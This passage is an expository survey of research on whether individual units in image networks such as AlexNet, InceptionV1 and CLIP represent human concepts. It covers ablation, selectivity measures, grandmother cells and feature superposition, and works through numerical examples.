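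The two-unit animal code shows how this can happen, because rotating it by 45 degrees lines its axes up with species and age. AlexNet's axes are more like those of the rotated code than those of the original, so something in training must favour them. A likely cause is that the network applies its fixed function to each unit separately, which makes the units' axes different from all other directions.

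This comparison with random directions is the best evidence that single units deserve attention, but it is limited because carefully chosen directions might match concepts better than units do. The test also shows that a network can classify equally well without units that match concepts. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training, also greatly reduced the number of these units in AlexNet, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

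### Adding and removing objects in generated pictures

A unit could match airplanes without the network using it to recognise them. The most vivid evidence that units have effects comes from networks that make pictures. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. Training improves both until the generator's pictures look realistic. People choose the photographs, for example only kitchens or only churches, but don't label them.

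Bau and colleagues measured how closely individual units in an image generator matched objects in the pictures it produced. In a generator that made pictures of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an overlap of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, and had nothing obvious in common except being tables. However, 31 of the 512 units in the same layer matched tables or parts of tables.

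They then changed the units and looked at what happened to the picture. To remove an object, they set a group of units to zero, and to add one, they set the same group to a fixed high value. They measured the effect of the group as

effect = (share of pixels with the object when the units are on − share when they are off) / usual share

If trees cover 30% of the picture with the units on, 10% with them off and 20% normally, the effect is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.20 = 1. Because objects tended to depend on several units, Bau and colleagues searched for small groups of units with a large effect.

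Turning off 20 of the generator's 512 units removed most people, curtains and windows from its pictures of conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned to treat some objects as optional and others as essential to the scene.

In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues turned off the 20 units that best matched trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The other objects stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had hidden them.

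Turning on 20 door units where the image showed a building added a door in a suitable size and style, most easily where there was already a window. Doing the same in the sky or on a tree had no effect. The door units were on in every case, so later layers must have blocked the door where it didn't fit. This suggests a fairly stable signal for "door here" whose effect depends on context. Smolensky described a stronger kind of context sensitivity for coffee, where the pattern itself changes.

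These experiments show that the units help cause what the generator draws and don't just indicate it. But they support a claim about small groups of units more than one about single units. Removing the 20 best tree units left half the tree area. One window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, yet the generator often drew windows while that unit was inactive. If the 20 door units only help to draw doors, the code is distributed only in van Gelder's weakest sense, in which an item has many units of its own, and is not the overlapping code that Smolensky and Clark had in mind. Establishing that would require checking what else each of the 20 units does.

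### Images made to excite one unit

Photographs that excite a unit can mislead in another way. If a unit responds to grass, and most of the grass in a collection of photographs has a dog on it, the unit's top images will be full of dogs. Researchers can avoid this problem by synthesising an image for the unit. They start with noise and repeatedly change each pixel in the direction that increases the unit's activation:

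x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here x is the brightness of a pixel, a is the activation of the unit, ∂a/∂x is how fast a rises as the pixel brightens, and η is the step size. This procedure changes the image and keeps the weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights to fit the images. For the grass unit, the procedure should produce an image of grass without dogs.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used several methods to study InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet. Their most careful case was for units that detect curves. Images synthesised to excite these units contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite them most. Each unit also responds to drawn curves at a particular angle. When a picture rotates, one unit stops responding as the unit for the next angle starts.

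The remaining evidence comes from the weights. The weights into a curve unit make it respond to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one, and later units use its output to detect circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own explanation, and it behaved much like the original. They think something else may still occasionally excite these units, but that such cases must be rare or weak.

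For more complicated concepts, the main example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is a unit that responds to dog heads seen from any angle. The network first detects left-facing and right-facing heads along two separate paths, which inhibit each other. A later unit responds to either. A unit for cars responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, the wheel units aren't constituents of the car unit, because they only excite it.

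Olah and colleagues present their conclusions as three deliberately speculative claims:

- *Features.* The basic elements of a network are features, which correspond to directions and can be understood. Often a single unit is such a direction.
- *Circuits.* Weights connect features into circuits, such as the one for dog heads, and researchers can read what a circuit computes from its weights.
- *Universality.* Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

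Olah and colleagues based the first claim partly on thousands of hours spent studying individual units, after which they believed that most could be understood. Units that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, are an important exception. They had only anecdotal evidence for universality, mainly that units for curves and a few other simple features turned up in several well-known networks. If universality also held for dogs and chairs, it would be much harder to dismiss human-like units as a quirk of one design.

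The first claim is also weaker than the single-unit claim in two ways. First, it allows features to be directions, though later researchers have blurred this distinction. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), for example, uses "unit" for directions as well. Second, a feature that researchers can understand need not be a concept that people already have. InceptionV1 has units that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth surface on the other. These probably help it find the edges of objects against a blurred background, but no everyday word describes what they detect. Such units fit Smolensky's subconceptual level very well.

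### Spider-Man in photographs, drawings and text

The units described so far respond to what things look like. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports units in CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, that respond to one subject in very different forms. One responds to photographs of a person in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of the character, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". A face unit in InceptionV1, by contrast, responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

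Goh and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer and judged that 76% could be interpreted. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense, and 6% remained obscure. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could be between 64% and 88%. They describe units for concepts such as emotions, regions, religions, seasons and styles of art.

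The most detailed example in "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" is a unit for Donald Trump, the only person who had a unit in every version of CLIP the researchers studied. They labelled about 650 images by hand. More than 90% of those that activated the unit very strongly were related to Trump. Photographs of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it less.

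CLIP represents most of the people it recognises by combinations of units, not by a unit for each person. Trump's unit, for example, helps to represent Pence. OpenAI also reported that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, although its researchers searched for a San Francisco unit and found none. So even the most striking collection of concept-like units covers only some of what the network can recognise. Goh and colleagues avoided the term "concept neurons" because they feared it would lead people to read too much into the units, which they preferred to think of as detectors for topics.

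Some of these units are better described as standing for topics. One for finance responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and when the researchers activated it with dollar signs, CLIP labelled a dog as a piggy bank. When they wrote "iPod" several times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5%. A person also connects the word with the object, but doesn't mistake one for the other. The units link the two without distinguishing them, or at least the rest of the network doesn't use the distinction.

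### Chairs that nobody labelled

In *Throwing light on black boxes*, the philosopher and computer scientist Ezequiel López-Rubio builds a general argument on the results from classifiers and GANs. The argument starts from the fact that nobody labels chairs for these networks. At most, a person labels a whole picture, for example as "dining room". Yet units for chairs, tables and trees appear in different networks that exchange no information.

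A network's designers choose the number of layers and the learning rule, and they build in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. But none of these choices is specific to chairs. The same design develops a unit for beds when it learns from pictures of bedrooms and a unit for trees when it learns from pictures of parks. López-Rubio concludes that many visual categories are not arbitrary human inventions, because they are present in the visual data. He also concludes that these categories do not depend on the structure of language, since the networks do not process grammar.

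He adds that some categories include their usual surroundings, citing the generator that did not draw a door in the sky. He is more cautious about the mind. If such networks are good models of the brain, the brain picks up these categories by itself, regardless of culture. If they are not, the results still show that very different systems can arrive at the same categories.

The fact that nobody labelled chairs doesn't show that people contributed nothing about them. People decided which rooms count as dining rooms, partly by their furniture, so the label "dining room" carries some information about chairs. López-Rubio can reply that GANs learn without labels, but people had sorted the GANs' training pictures into categories such as kitchens and churches. People also took the photographs, and they tend to photograph things they have words for.

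A better test is a network that learns from pictures without using human categories as targets. Bau and colleagues examined several such networks, trained to colour grey pictures, reassemble scrambled ones or predict the sound of a scene. Most of the detectors in these networks were for textures, and relatively few were for objects. A few of the networks had units for people's heads, so such units can develop without human labels. But in these networks, which date from 2017 or earlier, the task strongly influenced which categories appeared. Bau and colleagues suspected that units represent whatever concepts the task requires. On that view, grouping things as chairs is only one of many possible ways to divide up the data, and the task determines which one the network learns.

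López-Rubio deliberately defines a unit's category minimally, as the set of images that activate the unit above some threshold. He sets aside whether the categories are correct and whether different people would agree on them. By this definition, a chair unit that responds to a stool makes no mistake, because the stool belongs to its category. Clark's calibrational content has a similar problem with a unit that responds to both dogs and foxes. A category in López-Rubio's sense can be used to sort images, but it needn't support inference, planning or recombination.

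The result also depends on human interpreters, as López-Rubio acknowledges. Researchers look for units that match words and don't count units that track something without a name, so they find only human categories. The number of matching units is still informative, because a random rotation of the same layer produces far fewer matches.

López-Rubio's conclusion about language holds for this thin kind of category, since a system without grammar can separate chairs from other things. CLIP doesn't support this part of the argument, because it learns from captions. López-Rubio takes the result to count against the classical view, but Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept that networks contain chair units, since their argument is about how concepts combine.

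### Locke's triangle

López-Rubio takes his thin notion of a concept from the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who used image networks to defend the empiricist view that people acquire general ideas from experience by abstraction. John Locke had trouble explaining how they do this. The general idea of a triangle has to cover triangles with equal sides and with unequal ones, so he wrote in 1690 that it must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this, and he and David Hume proposed that people reason with one particular triangle as a stand-in for the rest. But people must then select a suitable example and ignore its irrelevant details. Hume couldn't explain this ability and called it "a kind of magical faculty".

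In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner argues that convolutional networks show how abstraction could work. They transform an image step by step into formats that tolerate more and more "nuisance variation", meaning differences that don't affect which category an object belongs to, such as a chair's position or the angle we see it from. He calls this transformational abstraction and thinks the mammalian brain does something similar.

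The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 illustrates this. It has one path for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. Suppose a left-facing head gives an activation of 1 on the first path and 0 on the second, and a right-facing head gives the reverse. A later unit that adds the two activations is at 1 in both cases. It represents a head that faces neither way in particular, although every head in the training pictures faced some way. If many layers repeat this step for position, size and lighting, the resulting representation can cover examples with incompatible properties. No single image has to contain all of those properties, which removes the apparent contradiction in Locke's description.

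Buckner thinks that networks can also go from a category to particular examples. The church generator does something like this, since the same setting of its door units produced different doors on different buildings, each with a definite size and style. This is close to what Berkeley and Hume needed, though the experimenters chose when to switch the units on.

Like López-Rubio, Buckner doesn't claim that the networks have concepts in the demanding sense that involves shared standards of correctness. His account also doesn't require single units to stand for concepts, because a whole layer could be tolerant to changes of position and angle even if none of its units matched a word. His account therefore supports the idea that a network can learn human-like categories mostly from experience, whether or not the single-unit claim is true.

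### Grandmother cells

In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers used selective units to challenge the connectionist claim that the mind and brain store all knowledge in distributed form. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother, in whatever form she appears. The name began as a joke. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969 about a fictional surgeon who had removed every cell for a patient's mother and then turned to grandmother cells.

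Bowers thinks the idea deserves to be taken seriously. He cites networks that developed local codes, such as his own for lists of words, and recordings of single neurons. Some epilepsy patients have electrodes deep in the brain for medical reasons, so researchers can record individual cells while the patients look at pictures. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that responded to particular people. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, one cell fired for photographs of the actor Halle Berry dressed as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors. Goh and colleagues had this cell in mind when they described CLIP's Spider-Man unit.

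The recordings look like a counterexample to the doctrine that all knowledge is distributed. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating object knowledge in the brain*, replied that Bowers had too narrow a view of distributed codes. In a sparse code, each item activates only a few units, and each unit is active for only a few items. The units in such a code are highly selective, but the code is still distributed by the 1986 definition.

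A researcher could easily mistake a sparse code for a local one. To take some invented numbers, suppose a patient knows 10,000 things, and each cell responds to a random 1% of them, or 100. The researcher shows 20 pictures of familiar things. A given cell has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of responding to none of them and about a 17% chance (20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹) of responding to exactly one. So about nine in ten of the cells that respond at all respond to just one picture. Each of these looks like a grandmother cell, even though it also responds to about 99 things the researcher didn't show.

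Quian Quiroga does not interpret the cells he recorded as grandmother cells. According to Roy, Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman objected that a cell is local only if it responds to a single class of things. Some of the cells responded to several related things, and one seemed to represent *Star Wars* in general. Roy answers that, by his criterion, any unit with a meaning by itself is local, so this cell is a local code for *Star Wars* even if it also helps to represent each of the characters.

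Bowers can't rely on that answer, because his own definition is stricter. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes him as requiring that a unit code for one familiar thing and not directly contribute to representing anything else. In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he complains that critics overlook the restriction to familiar things, since nobody ever proposed a cell for each unfamiliar face or new thought. The restriction answers objections based on experiments that used unfamiliar pictures, but it doesn't rule out a sparse code for familiar things.

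Patients have limited time, so researchers can test any one cell on only a small part of what a person knows. Artificial units don't have this limit. When Goh and colleagues tested CLIP's Trump unit on hundreds of images, its strongest responses were almost all to Trump, but it also responded more weakly to his associates and helped to represent them. Because of those weaker responses, the unit is not a local code for Trump under Bowers's definition.

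## Whether removing a unit removes the concept

Switching off tree units made an image generator draw fewer trees, but a unit in a classifier could match a concept and still contribute nothing to the network's answers. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, therefore sets two conditions for part of a model to represent a concept. The part must become active when the model receives instances of the concept, which he calls coactivation. Removing or manipulating the part must also remove or change the concept's functional role in the model's predictions. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve familiar sums without it.

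Both conditions need tightening. A unit that was active for every picture would coactivate with dogs, so a fair test also has to count its responses to other things. "Take away or change" covers very different outcomes. If a network without its dog unit misses one in ten of the dogs it used to recognise, removing the unit has changed the concept's role but hasn't taken it away. Freiesleben has the stronger reading in mind, since he says he would be convinced by a network where removing such units destroys the concept's role.

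He accepts that networks probably learn some human concepts, but he doubts that single units represent them. He mainly criticizes the overlap scores used in network dissection.

### Checking the numbers

The cut-off for calling a unit a detector is an overlap score of 0.04, which Freiesleben objects is surprisingly low and comes without explanation. Bau and colleagues defend it only as a way to compare networks. That defense doesn't show that a unit with a score of 0.05 detects anything.

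Freiesleben also says that even the best examples reach only 0.3. This fits the original results for classifiers, since Zhou and colleagues single out bus and airplane units in two deeper networks as good detectors with scores above 0.25. But Freiesleben takes 0.3 to mean that the unit and the concept match "only to 30%", which is too harsh. The dog unit in the earlier example scored 0.3 even though 60% of the region where it was on lay on dogs, and its highest possible score was only about 0.63.

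His other two figures are that up to 37 units in a network called ResNet match "airplane" and that only about a quarter of the listed concepts match any unit. Neither figure appears in the text of *Network Dissection*, but similar counts elsewhere make them believable. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) lists the units that network dissection labelled as bus detectors in one layer of each of three networks: 7 in VGG-16 trained on places, 17 in GoogLeNet trained on places, and 25 in GoogLeNet trained on objects. Many concepts also went unmatched in the VGG-16 network that Bau and colleagues studied, where the last convolutional layer matched 51 of the 335 kinds of object that their labelling program could detect.

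A missing unit counts against the single-unit claim only if the network has learned the concept, and a network that classifies places may never have learned to recognise forks. CLIP's lack of a San Francisco unit is better evidence, because CLIP could often recognise the city anyway. The large number of units per concept matters more for Freiesleben's second condition, since removing one of 25 bus units might have little effect even if the network depends on them as a group.

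### Scoring an invented unit

To test whether a unit stands for one class of pictures, researchers usually measure its selectivity, which is how much more strongly it responds to that class than to others. They use several measures of selectivity, and the same unit can score high on one and low on another.

Suppose a researcher shows a network 1,000 pictures, 100 from each of ten classes. One unit's activation is 6 for every dog picture. For each of the other nine classes, its activation is 10 for ten pictures and 0 for the remaining ninety.

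A common measure, the class selectivity index, compares average activations:

S = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average response to the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average response to all other pictures. The index is 0 if all the class averages are equal and 1 if the unit responds to only one class. The invented unit's average is 6 for dogs and 900/900 = 1 for everything else, so its index is (6 − 1)/(6 + 1), or about 0.71.

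Precision is the share of one class among the pictures that activate the unit most, for instance the top sixty. All sixty come from the ninety pictures with an activation of 10, and none of those ninety shows a dog, so the unit's precision for dogs is 0.

A unit can also have high precision and a low index. For example, a unit with an activation of 10 for every dog and 9 for everything else has perfect precision but an index of 1/19, or about 0.05.

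A researcher can measure how well a unit would work as a detector by choosing a threshold and calculating two rates. The hit rate is the share of dog pictures that activate the unit above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of other pictures that do. With a threshold of 5, the invented unit has a hit rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 10% (90 of 900). The difference between the two rates, here 0.9, is called informedness. Even with informedness this high, 90 of the 190 pictures above the threshold, or 47%, don't show a dog.

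### Monarch butterflies and buses

Gale's team, which included Jeffrey Bowers, applied these measures to AlexNet. They gave the network about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

Gale and colleagues examined 2,239 units in the final hidden layer. Of these, 1,487 had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit responded more strongly to every picture of one class than to any picture of another, although some units in Bowers's networks for lists of words had been this selective. The closest unit responded to 8% of the Monarch butterfly pictures more strongly than to any other picture.

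Another Monarch unit had a precision of 0.98 and an index of 0.92. An earlier study called units object detectors if their precision was above 0.75, so this one would have qualified. But 72 of the 1,241 Monarch pictures did not activate it at all. Its sixty strongest responses were to 59 Monarchs and one other picture, so a threshold just below those responses misses 95% of the Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold with the highest informedness, 0.82, over 99% of the pictures that activated the unit were not of Monarchs.

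They call this last figure a false alarm rate, but their methods define that rate as the share of other pictures above the threshold. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, and the hit rate can't exceed 100%, so the false alarm rate was at most 18%. Only about one picture in 580 showed a Monarch, so a detector that caught every Monarch and responded to 5% of the other pictures would still be wrong about 97% of the time it responded.

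On a test that gives Monarchs and other pictures equal weight, the unit would be right (1 + 0.82)/2, or 91%, of the time. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues presented as a success scored 85.6% on a test of that kind. The two groups therefore disagree less about how the units behave than about how good a detector has to be. Gale and colleagues accept that this is partly a question of terminology. They say one reasonable standard is that a unit should respond to most instances of its class, and to instances more often than to anything else. The second condition is easier to meet when the class is common, and the Monarch unit would meet it easily if half the pictures showed Monarchs.

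Gale and colleagues also tested the unit with the highest overlap score for "bus" in each of three networks. They used 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which showed buses.

| Network and training | Average activation for buses | Average for other pictures | Buses among the 100 strongest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, objects | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0% |
| GoogLeNet, places | 41.0 | 11.8 | 27% |
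| VGG-16, places | 157.6 | 15.2 | 53% |

The unit from the GoogLeNet trained on objects resembles the invented dog unit. On average it responds about three times as strongly to buses as to other things, yet none of its hundred strongest responses is to a bus. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so some of the apparent mistakes may be pictures with a bus in the background. Gale and colleagues think such units respond to unknown features that are more common in one class than in others. The Monarch unit, for instance, might respond to an orange and black pattern found in many Monarch pictures and some others. It would then be a poor detector of butterflies but possibly a good detector of a finer-grained feature, as Smolensky would expect.

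### One unit at a time

Ablation tests whether a network depends on a unit. The researcher switches the unit off, usually by setting its activation to zero for every picture, and checks what the network can still do, without retraining it.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from three networks that classified handwritten digits, small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and ImageNet photographs, respectively. They compared each unit's class selectivity index with the damage its removal did to overall performance. If performance depended mostly on selective units, the two should rise together. For the digits, the correlation was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing the less selective units tended to do more damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later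 ones showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, selective units mattered no more than others.

Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the five that did best on new pictures lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. They suggest that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network may be misleading.

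Part of the result follows from measuring damage as a drop in overall accuracy. Suppose a unit is perfectly selective for beds, so that its activation is 0 for every other picture. Setting it to 0 then changes nothing for those pictures. With 1,000 equally common classes, removing the unit can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network can no longer recognise a single bed. A less selective unit is active for more pictures, so removing it can do more damage. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, which raises the limit to ten points, so the choice of measure is unlikely to fully explain the result there.

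The class selectivity index can also miss human concepts that cover several classes. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animal and four of vehicle. A unit whose activation was 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle would be a perfect animal detector, but its index would be only (1 − 5/9)/(1 + 5/9), or about 0.29. Morcos and colleagues point out that they didn't test selectivity for features other than the classes.

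In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated this kind of experiment but measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points.

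Freiesleben considers these effects small and puts the average loss at around 8%, although that average does not appear in the paper's text. His reading is partly fair, since a network that loses 15 points on bedrooms can still recognise many of them. The figures for the worst-affected class also exaggerate a unit's importance somewhat, because the largest of 365 changes will be partly due to chance. But Zhou and colleagues ran the same test on random directions, produced by rotating the layer's axes, and removing these did less damage to the worst-affected class, so some of the effect is specific to the units.

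Zhou and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. A unit's class selectivity index was a poor predictor of how much removing it reduced overall accuracy, but a good predictor of how much accuracy fell on the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict which class that would be from the concepts a unit matched. Trained on units from three copies of AlexNet and tested on two others, it chose the correct class out of 365 39% of the time. However, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that only some units mattered to particular classes, while others mattered to most classes or didn't matter at all.

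### Twenty units and a ski resort

Removing several units at once does far more damage. Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed groups of units and tested the network on pictures they had not used for the ranking.

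| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | Choice among 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | – |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the top twenty units for ski resorts left the network hardly able to recognise them, while its overall accuracy barely changed. When only those twenty units were kept, it recognised ski resorts almost as well as before. The results were similar for the other scenes. Removing a scene's top twenty units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those twenty lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

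These are the clearest results in favour of the view that the network relies mainly on a few units to recognise each class. But the groups of units must overlap a great deal. Twenty units for each of 365 scenes makes 7,300 places, and there are only 512 units to fill them, so the average unit belongs to about 14 groups. The fall in overall accuracy also shows that the units are shared. A fall of 0.7 points averaged over 365 scenes is a total loss of about 255 points, and ski resorts can account for at most 100 of them, so more than half of the loss fell on other scenes.

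Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a concept tended to be important to many scenes. This makes sense for a snow unit, which could help the network recognize glaciers and igloos as well as ski resorts. The code is distributed with respect to scenes, because each scene depends on many units and each unit helps with many scenes, but it may still be much closer to local with respect to snow.

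The experiment supports a modest version of Freiesleben's second condition in the case of snow. Snow should matter to whether a network classifies a picture as a ski resort, and removing a snow unit makes that classification less accurate. A stricter test would use pictures of the same kinds of scene with and without snow. If the unit represents snow, removing it should mainly affect how the network classifies the snowy pictures.

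Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 airplane units from ResNet would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. He infers this from the small effects of removing single units, but such effects can add up. Zhou and colleagues removed units from AlexNet one after another, choosing those whose removal most reduced accuracy on a class. Accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points after five units were removed and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random groups of the same size made almost no difference. They chose units for their effect on a class rather than for matching one concept, so the experiment doesn't test Freiesleben's prediction directly, but it makes the prediction doubtful.

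### Copies or parts

Suppose a network has two dog units, each of which contributes 1 when a dog is present, and the network answers "dog" whenever their total is above 0.5. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the network's answers, but removing both makes it miss every dog. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, warn that this kind of redundancy can make a crucial property look unimportant when researchers remove one unit at a time.

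The small effect of removing one unit can't establish that each of the two units stands for dogs. The distributed code for four animals also still worked after the loss of any one unit, and none of its units stood for a single animal. If each of the two units did stand for dogs, the single-unit claim could still hold despite the redundancy, and the code would be distributed only in van Gelder's "extended" sense.

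The effect of removing the units depends on whether they are copies or parts. Copies would respond to the same pictures, and any one of them could support recognition without the others. Removing all of them would harm little except the recognition of dogs. If they are parts, one unit might respond to snouts and another to fur, and the fur unit might also help the network recognise bears. The concept of a dog would then be a pattern over units that have other uses, as Smolensky and Clark proposed.

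The ski resort units seem to represent parts of the scene, because they respond to four different things and the larger group is also used for other scenes. The bed unit is harder to classify. Without it, the network could still recognise many bedrooms, either because it had other bed units or because it also used lamps and curtains. If it relied on other bed units, the single-unit claim would hold in a weaker form, with many units each standing for beds. If it relied on lamps and curtains, the removed unit could still stand for beds, but no single unit would stand for "bedroom".

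Training also affects how heavily a network relies on individual units. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of that layer's units at each training step. Removing a single unit then lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class much less than it did in an AlexNet trained on the same pictures without this dropout. Far fewer of the dropout network's units matched human concepts, but its overall accuracy was only 2% lower.

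### Training for and against selectivity

Ablation can show that a finished network relies on a selective unit, but not that the network had to learn one. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

The average selectivity is calculated from the class selectivity indices of the units in the hidden layers. Training penalises selective units when α is negative and rewards them when it is positive.

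The network ResNet18, trained on small photographs from Tiny ImageNet, normally had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With a moderate penalty on selectivity, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With a stronger penalty, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without one. Accuracy fell below its usual level only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity to almost zero while losing about two points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity even slightly lowered accuracy, and a strong reward reduced ResNet18's accuracy to about 25%.

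The penalty could move selectivity from single units into combinations of units, as rotating the layer's axes would. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted combinations of units. In most layers, these also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the selectivity had not simply moved into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective combinations hardly changed, so the network could still separate the classes using them even when its single units were less selective.

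Freiesleben uses these results to argue that selective units give a network no advantage. The evidence is good for selectivity to whole classes. But the single-unit claim is about what selective units do in networks that have them, and a network can rely on a unit that a differently trained network does without. The penalty also applied to selectivity for classes rather than concepts. A unit that responded to wheels on many kinds of vehicle would have a lower selectivity index than a unit for one kind of vehicle, so it would be penalized less.

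It is also unclear why networks learn selective units at all. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, as it learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first pass through the training pictures, then fell within a few more passes in all but the last of the network's four main blocks of layers. Penalising selectivity in the earlier blocks from the start made the finished network less accurate, but starting the penalty at the fifth pass made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues suspect that the selective units in those blocks are remnants of a crude shortcut that helps the network early in training.

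In the last block, removing the most selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training, but in the earlier blocks it did less. This may explain part of the disagreement between the ablation studies, since Morcos and colleagues found their negative correlation mainly in early layers, while the results for beds, waterfalls and ski resorts come from the last convolutional layer of each network. All the image classifiers in these experiments use designs from 2015 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current vision models, many of which use a different design called a transformer.

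## Whether concepts lie in single units or in directions across many units

Switching off a unit shows what a network loses without it, but the result is hard to interpret if the unit responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such units polysemantic. InceptionV1, for example, has units that respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If a network can still tell cats from cars, the difference must show up in other units too, so concepts might lie in directions across many units.

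### Too many features for the units

A unit can mix concepts simply because of the choice of axes. For example, rotating the axes of the two-unit animal code by 45 degrees gives species and age one unit each.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that units can respond to several features for a reason that no rotation can remove. A layer with *n* units has at most *n* perpendicular directions. If it represents more than *n* features, some of their directions must overlap and some units must respond to several features. This feature superposition differs from Clark's superposed storage, in which the same weights hold many facts, because superposed storage can occur even in a layer with more units than features.

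Elhage and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as the presence of a cat. They found the term hard to define and settled loosely on any property that would reliably have its own unit in a large enough network. The directions that represent different features need not overlap much in a large layer, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units.

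### Three features in two units

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features and two units. Each feature has a direction of length 1, and the directions are 120 degrees apart. If the features are cat, car and tree, their directions could be (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1). The activation vector is the sum of the directions for whatever is in the picture. The second unit's activation is 0.5 for either a cat or a car alone, so it is a mixed unit like the one in InceptionV1.

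To read out a feature, a later unit multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. Any two of the three directions give −½ when multiplied in this way, so if f_i is the strength of feature *i*, its read-out is

r_i = f_i − ½ Σ_(j≠i) f_j

| In the picture | Activation vector | Cat read-out | Car read-out | Tree read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
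| Cat and car | (0, 1) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Cat, car and tree | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks use a fixed function called a rectifier, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0. When only a cat is present, this leaves 1 for the cat and 0 for the others. When a car is also present, both read-outs fall to ½, so a later unit with a threshold of 0.6 would not respond to either. This effect of one feature on another's read-out is a form of interference. When all three features are present, the directions cancel and no later layer can distinguish the picture from an empty one.

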